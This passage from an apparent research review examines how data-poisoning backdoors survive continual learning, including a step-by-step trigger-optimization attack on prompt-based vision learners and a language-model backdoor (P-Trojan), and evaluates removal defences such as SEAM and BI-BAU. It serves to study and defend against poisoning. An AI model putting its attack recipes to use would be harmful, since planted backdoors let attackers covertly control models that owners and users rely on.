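Training in two stages helped the backdoor survive even without a continual-learning method. Adding one raised the success rate after fine-tuning by a further 17 to 63 percentage points on CIFAR-10. All the backdoors worked at least 98% of the time before the owner changed the model, so a test at release would not have shown this difference. FT-SAM, then a state-of-the-art defence, removed most of the backdoors, whichever method the attacker had used.

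Anchoring, like LwF, constrains only the outputs on clean images, but its backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 best. The network already had the backdoor when Anchoring began, and the attacker used a low learning rate, so the penalty may have kept the network close to its original state and thereby preserved its response to the trigger. Preserving an existing backdoor is much easier than passing one to a new network, and it is closer to what LwF does.

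The continual-learning methods mattered less when Pham and colleagues added SAM. On CIFAR-10, the two-stage BadNets backdoor kept a success rate of 100% against all three defences even without a continual-learning method. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger images in ten classes, its success rate after fine-tuning was 70% without a continual-learning method and between 76% and 88% with one. Against NAD, though, the backdoor did slightly worse with A-GEM or Anchoring than with no such method. SAM wasn't enough without the second stage. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a one-stage backdoor trained with SAM fell to 3% after fine-tuning.

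Their explanation of how the two parts work together relies on curvature, as does Zhang and colleagues' account of Neurotoxin. SAM lowers the curvature of the backdoor's loss, and continual-learning methods reduce how far the weights move. Any method that keeps the weights near their old values therefore gives the trigger some protection, even if its importance scores don't account for the trigger.

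Another ablation gives better evidence about EWC, because the starting network was identical with and without it. Pham and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor and varied the learning rate of the clean second task. At 0.005 or less, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% with or without EWC. At 0.01, it fell to 7% without EWC but only to 82% with it. After the owner's fine-tuning, these rates were 6% and 80%.

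EWC preserved the backdoor at the higher learning rate, but it may have done so mainly by limiting how much the weights changed overall, rather than by identifying the ones behind the trigger. Accuracy on clean images after the second task was 85% with EWC and 90% without, so the penalty also held back ordinary learning. Halving the learning rate without EWC kept the whole backdoor and gave an accuracy of 91%. The comparison didn't include a penalty applied equally to every weight, which would have tested this explanation. The attacker also deliberately calculated importance from poisoned data, which an owner would do only by accident.

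### Comparing success rates across methods

The test of the latent task backdoor seems broader, since it covered six continual-learning methods. The backdoor's success rate averaged about 90% against both the regularization-based methods and replay. Taken at face value, this suggests that the owner's choice of method hardly affects a backdoor's success.

But the attacker spread the trigger over more neurons when attacking replay methods. Guo and colleagues took roughly the top 2% of neurons by importance as candidates, then used 70% of them (about 1.4% of all neurons) against regularization-based methods and 90% (about 1.8%) against replay. The extra neurons could have made up for replay protecting the trigger less well, producing the same averages, or they may have been unnecessary because both kinds of method protect it equally well.

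The comparison also doesn't include a model trained without any of the six methods. A latent backdoor might have reached 90% under plain training too, in which case none of the methods would explain its survival. It might instead have collapsed, which would mean that all six protected it about equally well. The controlled test with random neurons can't show which is right, because it changed where the attacker stored the trigger and kept the owner's method the same.

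### Varying only the strength of protection

None of these studies takes one backdoored model and varies only how strongly the owner protects old knowledge. The P-Trojan comparison keeps the backdoor fixed but only compares training with and without replay. The EWC ablation also keeps the backdoor fixed, but it only compares training with and without EWC, and the attacker applies EWC rather than the owner.

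A better experiment would save one poisoned network after its first task and train copies of it on the same clean tasks, with the same learning rate and number of steps. For EWC, the tester could set λ to 0, 1, 10 and 100, running each value once with importance scores from the poisoned data and once with scores from clean data. For replay, the tester could vary the weight of the stored examples, with and without poison in the buffer. The network should receive the task label, because EWC barely prevents forgetting without it.

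Plotting the attack success rate against accuracy on the first task's clean images would then show whether the two rise together. If stronger protection raised accuracy but the backdoor still faded, the method would be preserving the task but not the trigger. If both rose, another run with an equal penalty on every weight, adjusted to allow the same total change in the weights, would show whether the importance scores helped preserve the backdoor.

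The answer could depend on the type of trigger, so the experiment would need to test a plain black square, a trigger in important neurons and one aligned with the clean task. It should record the loss on triggered inputs as well as the success rate, because a backdoor can weaken considerably while its success rate stays close to 100%.

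## Whether what survives is a backdoor or an adversarial pattern

A trigger that still works after many clean updates doesn't prove that the model has kept the backdoor, because the trigger might also work on a model that was never trained on poisoned data. An adversarial example is an image with small, carefully computed changes that make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer, and some patterns have this effect when added to almost any image. If the attacker's trigger is one of these patterns, its success after ten clean tasks can't show whether the poisoned data still affects the model.

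A black square in a corner is unlikely to fool a model trained without poison, apart from the errors it causes by covering part of the image. A trigger that the attacker computes is much more likely to do so. Suppose an attacker adjusts a faint pattern until it makes many versions of a surrogate model label airplanes as cars. The owner's model will probably make the same mistake, with or without poisoned training images. A clean-model control can distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial pattern. The tester trains a second model on the same tasks without the poison and measures how often the trigger works on it.

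Nguyen, Tran and Ho ran this control on their own attack in *Attack On Prompt*, and one version of the attack failed it badly.

### How prompts steer a frozen network

The attack targets prompt-based learners built on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a vector. The owner keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and trains only an output layer and the prompts, which are extra vectors that the network processes together with the patches. Changing the prompts can therefore change the network's output for the same image. These learners don't need to store old images, which suits owners who can't keep their suppliers' data.

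L2P, the first learner of this kind, has a pool of prompts, each with its own key, which is another learned vector. The frozen network first processes the image without any prompts and produces a summary vector, q(x). L2P then computes the cosine similarity between this vector and each key k_i:

q(x) · k_i / (‖q(x)‖ ‖k_i‖)

For each image, Learning to Prompt (L2P) uses the few prompts whose keys best match the image's summary vector. Training adjusts these prompts to reduce classification errors and moves their keys closer to that vector. DualPrompt, a later design, has some prompts that all tasks share and others for particular tasks. Prompt gradient projection (PGP) works with either design and limits forgetting by restricting the directions in which the prompts can change.

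An attacker can exploit the selection step. Suppose the network usually selects prompts 3 and 7 for clean pictures of airplanes. The attacker supplies pictures of cars with a faint pattern that moves their summary vectors toward the key of prompt 2, so training adjusts prompt 2 to favor the answer "car". The network will then also select prompt 2 for an airplane with the same pattern, and call it a car. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked DualPrompt with PGP, triggered images matched prompt 2 best, while clean images matched it least. Later clean training would therefore seldom change that prompt, which may help explain why the backdoor lasts.

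However, the frozen network computes the summary vector, so the pattern moves that vector in the same way whether or not the owner's data are poisoned. The poison affects only the later steps, by changing the learner's keys, prompts and output layer.

### Optimizing the trigger against a changing learner

The threat model assumes that different suppliers provide the images for different classes and that one supplier is the attacker. The attacker can't change labels or see the owner's model, and can alter at most 25 images, which is 0.1% of ImageNet-R, a dataset with 200 classes. The trigger can change each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, though the attacker triples its strength at test time. The attacker wants the model to assign any image with the trigger to the attacker's class.

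The attacker prepares the trigger on a surrogate L2P learner, using a public dataset such as TinyImageNet:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate's prompts on one part of the public data, together with clean images of the attacker's own class.
2. They adjust the pattern for 100 passes so that the surrogate assigns images carrying it to the attacker's class.
3. They train the prompts on the rest of the public data, to imitate the owner's later updates.
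4. They alternate between adjusting the pattern and updating the prompts, for ten rounds in the ImageNet-R tests and five in the tests on CUB200, a set of 200 bird species.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent after the last task. The attacker's class was in the first task, and the learner had to choose among all the classes.

| Learner | CUB200, 5 tasks | ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks |
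|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| L2P with PGP | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| DualPrompt | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| DualPrompt with PGP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| HiDe-Prompt | – | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| CODA-Prompt | – | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

Accuracy on clean images changed by about one percentage point at most. CODA-Prompt may have resisted best because it combines all its prompts instead of selecting a few, so the clean ones still influence the answer. Training on nine later tasks made almost no difference to the attack on L2P, which succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker's class came in the first of ten tasks and 99.9% when it came in the last.

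The attacker's setup also resembled the owner's. The surrogate used L2P's settings, and every learner except HiDe-Prompt started from the same type of transformer with the same pre-training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that HiDe-Prompt's different pre-training may explain its lower attack success rates. Attacks might succeed less often than in these tests if the owner used a network unfamiliar to the attacker.

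### The same trigger on clean learners

Nguyen and colleagues optimized triggers with two different losses, softmax with cross-entropy, which is the usual choice for classifiers, and binary cross-entropy (BCE). They tested both kinds of trigger on learners that had never trained on poisoned images. The table compares those results with the success rates of the finished attack, which uses BCE, on poisoned learners. All figures are percentages.

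| Learner | ImageNet-R tasks | Softmax trigger, clean learner | BCE trigger, clean learner | BCE trigger, poisoned learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 10 | 74 | 0 | 99.6 |
| DualPrompt | 5 | 34 | 0 | 99.6 |
| DualPrompt | 10 | 43 | 0 | 99.3 |
| DualPrompt | 20 | 97 | 0 | 96.2 |

In the last row, the softmax trigger worked 97% of the time on a clean learner, and the BCE trigger worked 96% of the time on a poisoned one. The clean learner had no backdoor, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that a backdoor survived.

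Even when the softmax trigger failed on a clean learner, it usually came close. The attacker's class was among the learner's top five answers for at least 92% of triggered images. With the BCE trigger, this figure was never above 2.7%, about the same as picking five of the 200 classes at random.

They blame the way softmax makes classes compete. The gradient of the softmax loss with respect to the score of the attacker's class is that class's probability minus 1, and the probability depends on every other class's score. With BCE, the gradient depends only on the class's own score, s_t:

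σ(s_t) − 1, where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Suppose the attacker's class and one other class both have a score of 5, and all other scores are very low. The softmax probability is 50% and the gradient is −0.5, so the optimization keeps raising the score of the attacker's class. With BCE the gradient is only −0.007, because a score of 5 is already high enough regardless of the other class's score. According to Nguyen and colleagues, softmax therefore produces a pattern that raises the attacker's class so far above the others that the pattern works without the poison.

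This is plausible but incomplete. The BCE gradient for every other class is σ(s_j), which is always positive, so BCE also pushes those classes' scores down. In the example, it pushes the rival's score down almost as hard as it can. The published procedure uses softmax in the second stage and switches to BCE only for the alternating rounds, so those rounds must have removed most of any adversarial effect the earlier stage created. The control shows that the finished trigger depends on poison, but it doesn't confirm the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some competition between classes is necessary and that using BCE alone might weaken the attack.

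Varying the amount of poison gives further evidence that the finished attack is a real backdoor. With L2P and ten tasks, the success rate was 0% with no poisoned images, 92% with five and 99.6% with 25. An adversarial pattern would work about equally well in all three cases.

The control can also change how we interpret a trigger that fades. Narcissus, an earlier attack, optimizes its trigger on a clean surrogate without the alternating rounds or BCE. On CUB200, with TinyImageNet as the surrogate data, its final success rate was about 14% against L2P and 43% against DualPrompt. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting. But the trigger may have worked partly as an adversarial pattern, in which case the updates could have weakened that effect without erasing any backdoor. Testing the trigger on a clean learner after each task would have shown how much of the decline came from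 forgetting and how much from a weaker adversarial effect.

### Patterns that survive without poison

Adversarial patterns made for one model usually lose much of their effect when that model learns new classes. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu and colleagues propose SAE, a method meant to make them last. SAE involves no poisoning, because the attacker can't see or influence the training data. The attacker does have a copy of the model after its first task and knows the names of all the classes it will learn.

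SAE computes a single pattern that should make any image look like the target class, such as a skyscraper. It uses CLIP, a public model that represents images and text in the same space. SAE adjusts the pattern so that adding it to an image moves the image's representation toward the text for the target class and away from the text for the other classes. A second loss makes the first-task model assign the image to the target class. SAE leaves out public images that already resemble the target class and randomly rotates, scales and shifts the rest, so that the pattern doesn't depend too closely on particular images.

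Later versions of the model will still need to recognize skyscrapers, so a pattern with the general features of a skyscraper should outlast one that exploits the quirks of the first version. The results on CIFAR-100 support this. A pattern optimized only on the first model had an average success rate of 22%. Adding the CLIP component raised it by 21 points, and the complete method reached 50%.

These averages cover ten target classes, nine learning methods and all ten versions of each model. Without the first version, SAE's overall average on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 was 35%. The 31-point advantage that Liu and colleagues report is over the average of six other attacks. SAE beat the best of them by about 18 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet-100.

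The table gives results, in percent, for six of the learning methods. BiC and WA correct the bias toward new classes, and PodNet uses distillation.

| Learner | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100, SAE success | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100, SAE success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 26 | 9 | 25 | 6 |
| Replay | 58 | 38 | 59 | 19 |
| iCaRL | 63 | 36 | 58 | 22 |
| BiC | 60 | 53 | 62 | 25 |
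| WA | 66 | 64 | 67 | 24 |
| PodNet | 56 | 85 | 67 | 84 |

The pattern lasted better in every learner that protected old knowledge than under plain fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model forgets so much under plain fine-tuning that it misclassifies most images anyway. A model that no longer recognizes skyscrapers will also stop responding to a pattern that resembles one.

This makes it harder to tell whether protection against forgetting preserves backdoors. Suppose an experimenter had poisoned the first task, used a trigger like SAE's and found success rates of 9% with plain fine-tuning and 38% with replay. They might conclude that replay had preserved the backdoor, although the same difference appears in models with no backdoor. A comparison of learning methods therefore needs a clean control for each method.

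SAE was less reliable than the prompt attack. Across five learning methods on CIFAR-100, its average success rate was 87% when the target was "bicycle" and 18% when it was "cloud". The average was below 50% for five of the ten targets, although Liu and colleagues claim it was above 50% for all of them. The softmax trigger reached 97% on a clean DualPrompt learner, so a high success rate alone doesn't rule out an adversarial pattern.

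SAE also casts doubt on whether BCE generally prevents adversarial patterns, because its loss on the first-task model is a form of BCE and its patterns still work without poison. SAE starts with images of other classes and has to make the model classify them as the target, whereas the prompt attack optimizes its trigger on images that already belong to the attacker's class. This difference may matter more than the choice of loss.

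### Optimized triggers that still need the control

The trigger in PBTO, the class-incremental attack that optimizes over a series of surrogate states, could easily be adversarial. SAE looks for one pattern that makes every version of the owner's model choose the target class, and PBTO does nearly the same with versions of its surrogate. If the surrogate is clean, this part of the attack is a search for an adversarial pattern, and the attacker adds the poison afterwards. The abstract of *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* gives no success rate for an unpoisoned model, so PBTO's high final success rate could reflect a lasting backdoor, an adversarial pattern or some of both.

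For P-Trojan, the language-model attack based on gradient alignment, Cui and colleagues report the accuracy of backdoor-free models in their main table but not their attack success rate (ASR). They had already fine-tuned these models on the same tasks, so they could have measured the ASR as a control by adding the trigger to the test prompts.

P-Trojan's trigger is probably less adversarial than PBTO's, because it is optimized for similar gradients rather than for tokens that produce the attacker's reply. An unpoisoned model also seems unlikely to refuse to judge a film review because of a few odd tokens at the end. BadNet-CE's trigger is more likely to be adversarial, because its tokens are optimized directly for that refusal, much like an adversarial attack on a language model. P-Trojan's result may well hold up against the control, but nobody has reported the control result.

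The control is less necessary for triggers that the attacker doesn't optimize. Zhong and colleagues still ran it for their checkerboard trigger, including on split CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues ran it for their command-line agents.

### What each outcome would mean

If a trigger almost never works on a clean model but keeps working on the poisoned one, the poisoned model has retained something it learned from the poison. If the trigger works equally well on both, the fact that it still works is not evidence that a backdoor has persisted. The poisoned model might still contain one, but the pattern's adversarial effect would mask it. Testing the pattern at lower strength could help reveal the backdoor.

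Many results could fall between these extremes, and the persistence ratio is then misleading. Suppose a trigger works on 100% of images when the attacker implants the backdoor and on 80% after later training, which gives a persistence ratio of 80%. If the same trigger works on 75% of images in a clean model both times, the poison added 25 percentage points at first and 5 at the end, so only a fifth of its contribution survived.

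The clean model also has to go through the same updates as the backdoored one. The softmax trigger succeeded 34% of the time on clean DualPrompt learners with five tasks and 97% of the time on those with 20. These were separate learners, not one model measured over time, but the difference shows that a control with few tasks can't replace one with many. Running the control adds a modest amount of training time in experiments of this size. Nguyen and colleagues report eight to ten hours for their ImageNet-R learners.

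### Why the difference matters to a defender

An attacker who wants a model to misread a stop sign may not care why the model misreads it. If a pattern works without poisoning, the attacker can skip the poisoning and avoid the risk of someone noticing it. One reason to prefer a real backdoor is that defences against adversarial examples can weaken an adversarial pattern. Nguyen and colleagues give this as their reason for changing their loss.

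A model's owner has to tell a backdoor from an adversarial pattern because the remedies differ. An owner who finds a backdoor can remove the poisoned images, return to an earlier version of the model or stop using the supplier. None of these steps helps against an adversarial pattern, which would work just as well on a model retrained from clean data. An owner who mistakes an adversarial pattern for a backdoor might also blame a supplier who did nothing wrong.

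Adversarial training, a defence against adversarial patterns that includes altered images in the training data, reduced SAE's success against iCaRL from 71% to 41% when the target was "skyscraper". It also reduced clean accuracy from 75% to 62%, a large loss for an owner whose actual problem is a few poisoned images.

Some backdoor detectors depend on the distinction between backdoors and adversarial patterns. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the model assign all images to that class. It can find such patterns even in clean models, so it flags a model only if one class needs an abnormally small pattern. The BCE attack on L2P evaded this test after the first, fifth and tenth tasks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking whether the learner keeps selecting the same prompts for suspicious images, but an adversarial pattern might also cause this, since clean learners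 also use the frozen network to compute the summary vector.

The same confusion can distort tests of backdoor removal. If a trigger works on 74% of images in a clean model, a defence that erased every trace of the poison would still leave a success rate of about 74%, and would seem to have failed without the clean-model control.

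## Whether forgetting can be used to remove a backdoor

An owner who finds a backdoor could try to make the model forget it. The learning-rate schedules in the drift experiments did this indirectly by making the backdoor fade faster. A more drastic approach is to make the model forget nearly everything, including the backdoor, and then retrain it on only the clean task.

### Forgetting everything and relearning the clean task

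Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, propose a method of this kind called SEAM. The defender needs some clean data but doesn't have to know the trigger, or even whether the model has a backdoor. There are two steps:

1. The defender gives a small set of clean images random wrong labels and trains the model on them, drawing new wrong labels for each pass. This stops once the model's accuracy on the true labels falls below a threshold, which is 20% for ten classes.
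2. The defender trains the model on other clean images with correct labels, until its accuracy reaches 97% of the original.

To explain why wrong labels change a well-trained model more than correct ones do, Zhu, Tang and colleagues treat the network as approximately linear in its weights. If the defender trains model f on images X with labels y, its output for any input x then changes by about

φ(x) φ(X)ᵀ [φ(X) φ(X)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ (y − f(X))

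Here φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, I is the identity matrix and λ is a regularization constant. The last factor, the residual, is the labels minus the model's current predictions. If the model gives "airplane" a probability of 99% for a picture of an airplane, the residual for that class is 0.01 if the label is correct and −0.99 if it is wrong.

They conclude that wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible with a given set of images, but for more than two classes, their proof shows only that wrong labels maximize an upper and a lower bound on forgetting. The amount of forgetting also depends on φ(x)φ(X)ᵀ, which measures how far the triggered input and the clean images rely on the same weights. If the two shared no weights, training on wrong labels would leave the backdoor intact. In a CIFAR-10 test, they shared enough that one pass over 1,000 clean images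 with wrong labels brought both clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero.

By the same formula, the second step changes the model's outputs most on inputs that resemble the recovery images. Zhu, Tang and colleagues argue that only clean test images resemble them, so only the clean task returns. This can't be the whole explanation, because a triggered image is mostly an ordinary picture. After SEAM, the ASR on a ResNet-18 was 2% to 3%, well below the 10% that random guessing would give. The recovery step must therefore have trained the network to classify triggered images correctly too, probably because the recovery data reinforce an image's ordinary features and never link the trigger to the attacker's label.

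The clean task returns quickly because the wrong labels mostly change the layers near the output. The early layers still detect the same features, so the network doesn't have to learn them again.

With 50 CIFAR-10 images for forgetting and 5,000 for recovery, SEAM reduced the ASR of two attacks from about 100% to below 4% on four networks. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. To combine the two results, Zhu, Tang and colleagues define fidelity as

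(accuracy after removal − ASR after removal) / accuracy before removal

On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, SEAM's fidelity was 96%, compared with 81% for neural attention distillation (NAD) and 40% for continued training on the same amount of clean data. With about 50 clean images, SEAM's fidelity was 85% and NAD's was 19%. SEAM's average fidelity was at least 88% in each of five sets of image and language models from a backdoor-detection competition, and it took less than a minute per model.

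SEAM did worse when the backdoor used much the same features as the clean task. Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to give triggered and clean images similar representations inside the network, still had an ASR of about 22% after SEAM. Adversarial patterns, which need no poisoning, kept an ASR of 43% to 60%. Relearning the clean task may bring back the features these patterns exploit.

### Conditions for complete unlearning

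SEAM damages the clean task and then repairs it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to remove only the backdoor. They describe implanting and removing a backdoor as three stages of training, first on the clean task, then on the backdoor and then on the unlearning task. The weights start at θ_0 and are θ_c, θ_b and θ_u after the three stages.

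A poisoned model usually learns the clean task and the backdoor together, so this order is an idealization. To justify it, Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained a network on the two tasks in both orders and got similar results. But when the backdoor came first, the clean stage still included 1% of the poisoned images, so the experiment doesn't show that the backdoor would have survived training on clean images alone.

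Unlearning is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as the clean model, on both clean inputs x_c and triggered inputs x_b:

f_u(x_c) = f_c(x_c) and f_u(x_b) = f_c(x_b)

They derive two conditions for approaching this, where x_u is any example in the unlearning task and the gradient is with respect to the weights:

∇f(x_u) ∥ (θ_b − θ_c)

∇f(x_u) ⊥ (θ_c − θ_0)

The first condition means that unlearning should push the weights back along the line on which the backdoor moved them. The second means that it should move them perpendicular to the direction in which the clean task moved them, so that it doesn't disturb clean knowledge.

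The derivation again treats the network as linear. The output on a triggered input then matches the clean model's if

∇f(x_b) · [(θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c)] = 0

Zhu, Wei and colleagues make the product of the gradient and the remaining weight change zero by requiring the two weight changes to cancel exactly. They call the resulting conditions necessary, but the product is also zero if the remaining weight change is at right angles to the gradient. SEAM deliberately violates the second condition and still removes simple backdoors.

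The proposed method, BI-BAU, approximates the clean model and the trigger because the defender has neither. It alters clean images until the backdoored model misclassifies them, while trying to keep them recognizable, and then trains the model on them with correct labels. One version assumes that the defender knows the attacker's target class, and the other doesn't.

BI-BAU also uses EWC's importance scores in two ways. An ordinary EWC penalty protects the weights that matter for clean images. A second term encourages change in the weights that matter for the altered images:

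1 / [1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀ F_u (θ_b − θ)]

F_u contains the weights' importance scores for the altered images. The term containing F_u shrinks as the weights important for those images move away from their backdoored values, so minimizing it promotes forgetting.

### How BI-BAU compares with earlier defences

A backdoor that a defence seems to have removed can return after brief retuning. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* attributes this to the repaired weights staying too close to the backdoored ones. Zhu, Wei and colleagues retuned each repaired model on one to five poisoned images and about ten clean ones. The table gives average percentages over ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Each defence could use 5% of the training data, which was known to be clean.

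| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR after removal | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 97 | – |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructs the trigger) | 86 | 25 | 68 |
| ANP (prunes neurons) | 86 | 17 | 51 |
| RNP (prunes neurons) | 85 | 27 | 53 |
| SAU (trains on adversarial examples) | 84 | 11 | 78 |
| PAM (built to resist retuning) | 83 | 13 | 45 |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 84 | 4 | 12 |
| Training on the real trigger with correct labels | 87 | 0 | 10 |

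BI-BAU came close to the results in the last row, which require knowledge that a defender rarely has. But its settings depended on the attack. Zhu, Wei and colleagues used a higher learning rate and a weaker EWC penalty, among other changes, for backdoors that share features with the clean task. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose settings this way, so the averages probably overstate how well BI-BAU would do in practice.

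The results were also weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where the same version of BI-BAU had an average ASR of 32% after retuning, and 97% for an attack called SIG. When an attacker made the backdoor's features resemble those of the target class, BI-BAU kept the ASR at about 6% but reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 75%. The comparison leaves out SEAM, so we don't know which method works better under the same conditions.

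Protecting clean knowledge while removing a backdoor may also protect the backdoor. In one ablation, Zhu, Wei and colleagues added only the two terms that preserve clean knowledge, EWC and distillation, to plain adversarial training. Average clean accuracy rose from 85% to 87%, but the average attack success rate (ASR) after retuning rose from 66% to 75%, and it increased for all four attacks tested. For BadNets, the ASR before retuning also rose, from 17% to 40%. The EWC scores came from clean data, so even scores computed without triggered examples may help preserve a backdoor, though the ablation didn't separate the effect of EWC from that of distillation. Adding the terms that target the backdoor lowered the average ASR after retuning to 6%.

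### Removal in a model that keeps learning

Neither team tried its method on a model that went on to learn new tasks. For SEAM, the closest test was fine-tuning repaired models on 10,000 images, some of them poisoned. When more than 4% of the images were poisoned, the attack success rate was at least 89%. Zhu, Tang and colleagues describe this as reviving a dormant backdoor, but 400 poisoned images might be enough to plant a new one. They didn't run the same fine-tuning on a model that had never had a backdoor.

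SEAM would be risky for a continual learner with no old data. Suppose a classifier has learned airplanes and cars, then birds and cats, and the owner has kept data only for birds and cats. Training on SEAM's wrong labels would make the classifier forget all four classes, and the recovery step could restore only birds and cats. SEAM therefore needs trusted examples of every class the owner wants to keep, which a clean replay buffer could provide.

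The owner might also have to repeat the removal, since each update can add new poisoned data. SEAM reduced the accuracy of clean models by about one percentage point on average. Its recovery step can stop at 97% of the accuracy the model had just before removal, so in the worst case ten repetitions would leave 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of the original accuracy. Basing the target on the original accuracy each time would prevent this gradual loss, but recovery might then need more clean data.

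Methods that protect against forgetting could undo the removal of a backdoor. If the owner saved EWC's old weight values before the removal, the next update will pull the model back toward its backdoored state. To prevent this, the owner would have to save new values and recalculate the importance scores after the removal. LwF would need a saved copy of the repaired model. Even then, both methods might preserve any part of the backdoor that remains. A replay buffer that still contains poisoned images could reteach the backdoor, though probably more slowly than in the retuning test, where poisoned images made up as much as a third of the data.

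Research on removing personal data from models has a similar problem. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* points out that current unlearning methods with formal guarantees don't account for how a continual learner changes over successive updates. Its theory covers privacy, so it doesn't guarantee protection against backdoors.

Both sets of tests also omit the attacks designed to survive continual learning. SEAM leaves the early layers mostly unchanged, and PBTO, the class-incremental attack, anchors its trigger in those layers. P-Trojan's trigger benefits from clean training on the original task, which SEAM's recovery step provides. SEAM might still break the link between these triggers and the attacker's output, but we can't tell from its results on simpler backdoors.

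### What an owner can check at each update

Inspecting a random sample of incoming data works only if the poison is visible and common. With a poison ratio of 5%, an owner would need to inspect about 60 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. At 0.1%, which was enough to damage EWC in the checkerboard experiments, the owner would need to inspect about 3,000. Activation clustering automates part of this search, but it needs a network trained on the data.

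Lin and colleagues assume that the defender knows which classes belong to the current task. Rejecting any label outside that list would take little effort and would stop an attacker from giving new images an old class's label. It wouldn't catch the checkerboard attack, whose false label belonged to the poisoned task. *PACOL* (2023) describes poisoned images that keep their original labels and make a learner forget a chosen task. In its tests, these were harder to filter out than other poison. Checking labels therefore isn't enough to catch all poisoned data, although these images don't plant a backdoor.

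A replay buffer of 200 images is small enough to inspect by hand, and removing even a few poisoned ones can matter. When Zhu, Tang and colleagues put one triggered image among SEAM's 5,000 recovery images, average fidelity fell from 98% to 95%. With 50, it fell to 65%. An owner should therefore check the buffer before using it for either recovery or replay. Inspection won't reveal an invisible trigger, and a clean buffer can still help preserve a backdoor like P-Trojan's.

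An owner who receives a partly trained model can compare its architecture with the expected one. This check takes little effort and could expose a separate network added to handle triggered inputs, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor stored in ordinary weights. Removal can also fail. I-BAU, one of the defences that Guo and colleagues' latent attack evaded, left an average attack success rate of 34% in BI-BAU's main comparison.

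The owner could run SEAM or BI-BAU on every received model without first detecting a backdoor. BI-BAU took about seven minutes on a ResNet-18 and 16 minutes on a vision transformer, so the loss of accuracy may matter more than the computing time. In a system that receives new weights every round, even a small loss each time could add up.

Measuring accuracy on each old task after an update reveals forgetting but not a backdoor. Searching for an unknown trigger takes longer than this measurement. Neural Cleanse took about 28 minutes to search for and remove a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and more than two hours on a larger network. It searches each class separately, so the search would take longer as a class-incremental learner gained classes.

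Testing is much easier if the owner has caught some poisoned images. The owner can put the trigger from those images on clean images from every old task and run the clean-model control. After a removal, the owner can retune copies of the repaired model and the clean one on a few of the caught images. If the repaired model regains the backdoor much faster than the clean model learns it, the removal was incomplete. It therefore makes sense to keep poisoned images for testing and store them where no later update can train on them.
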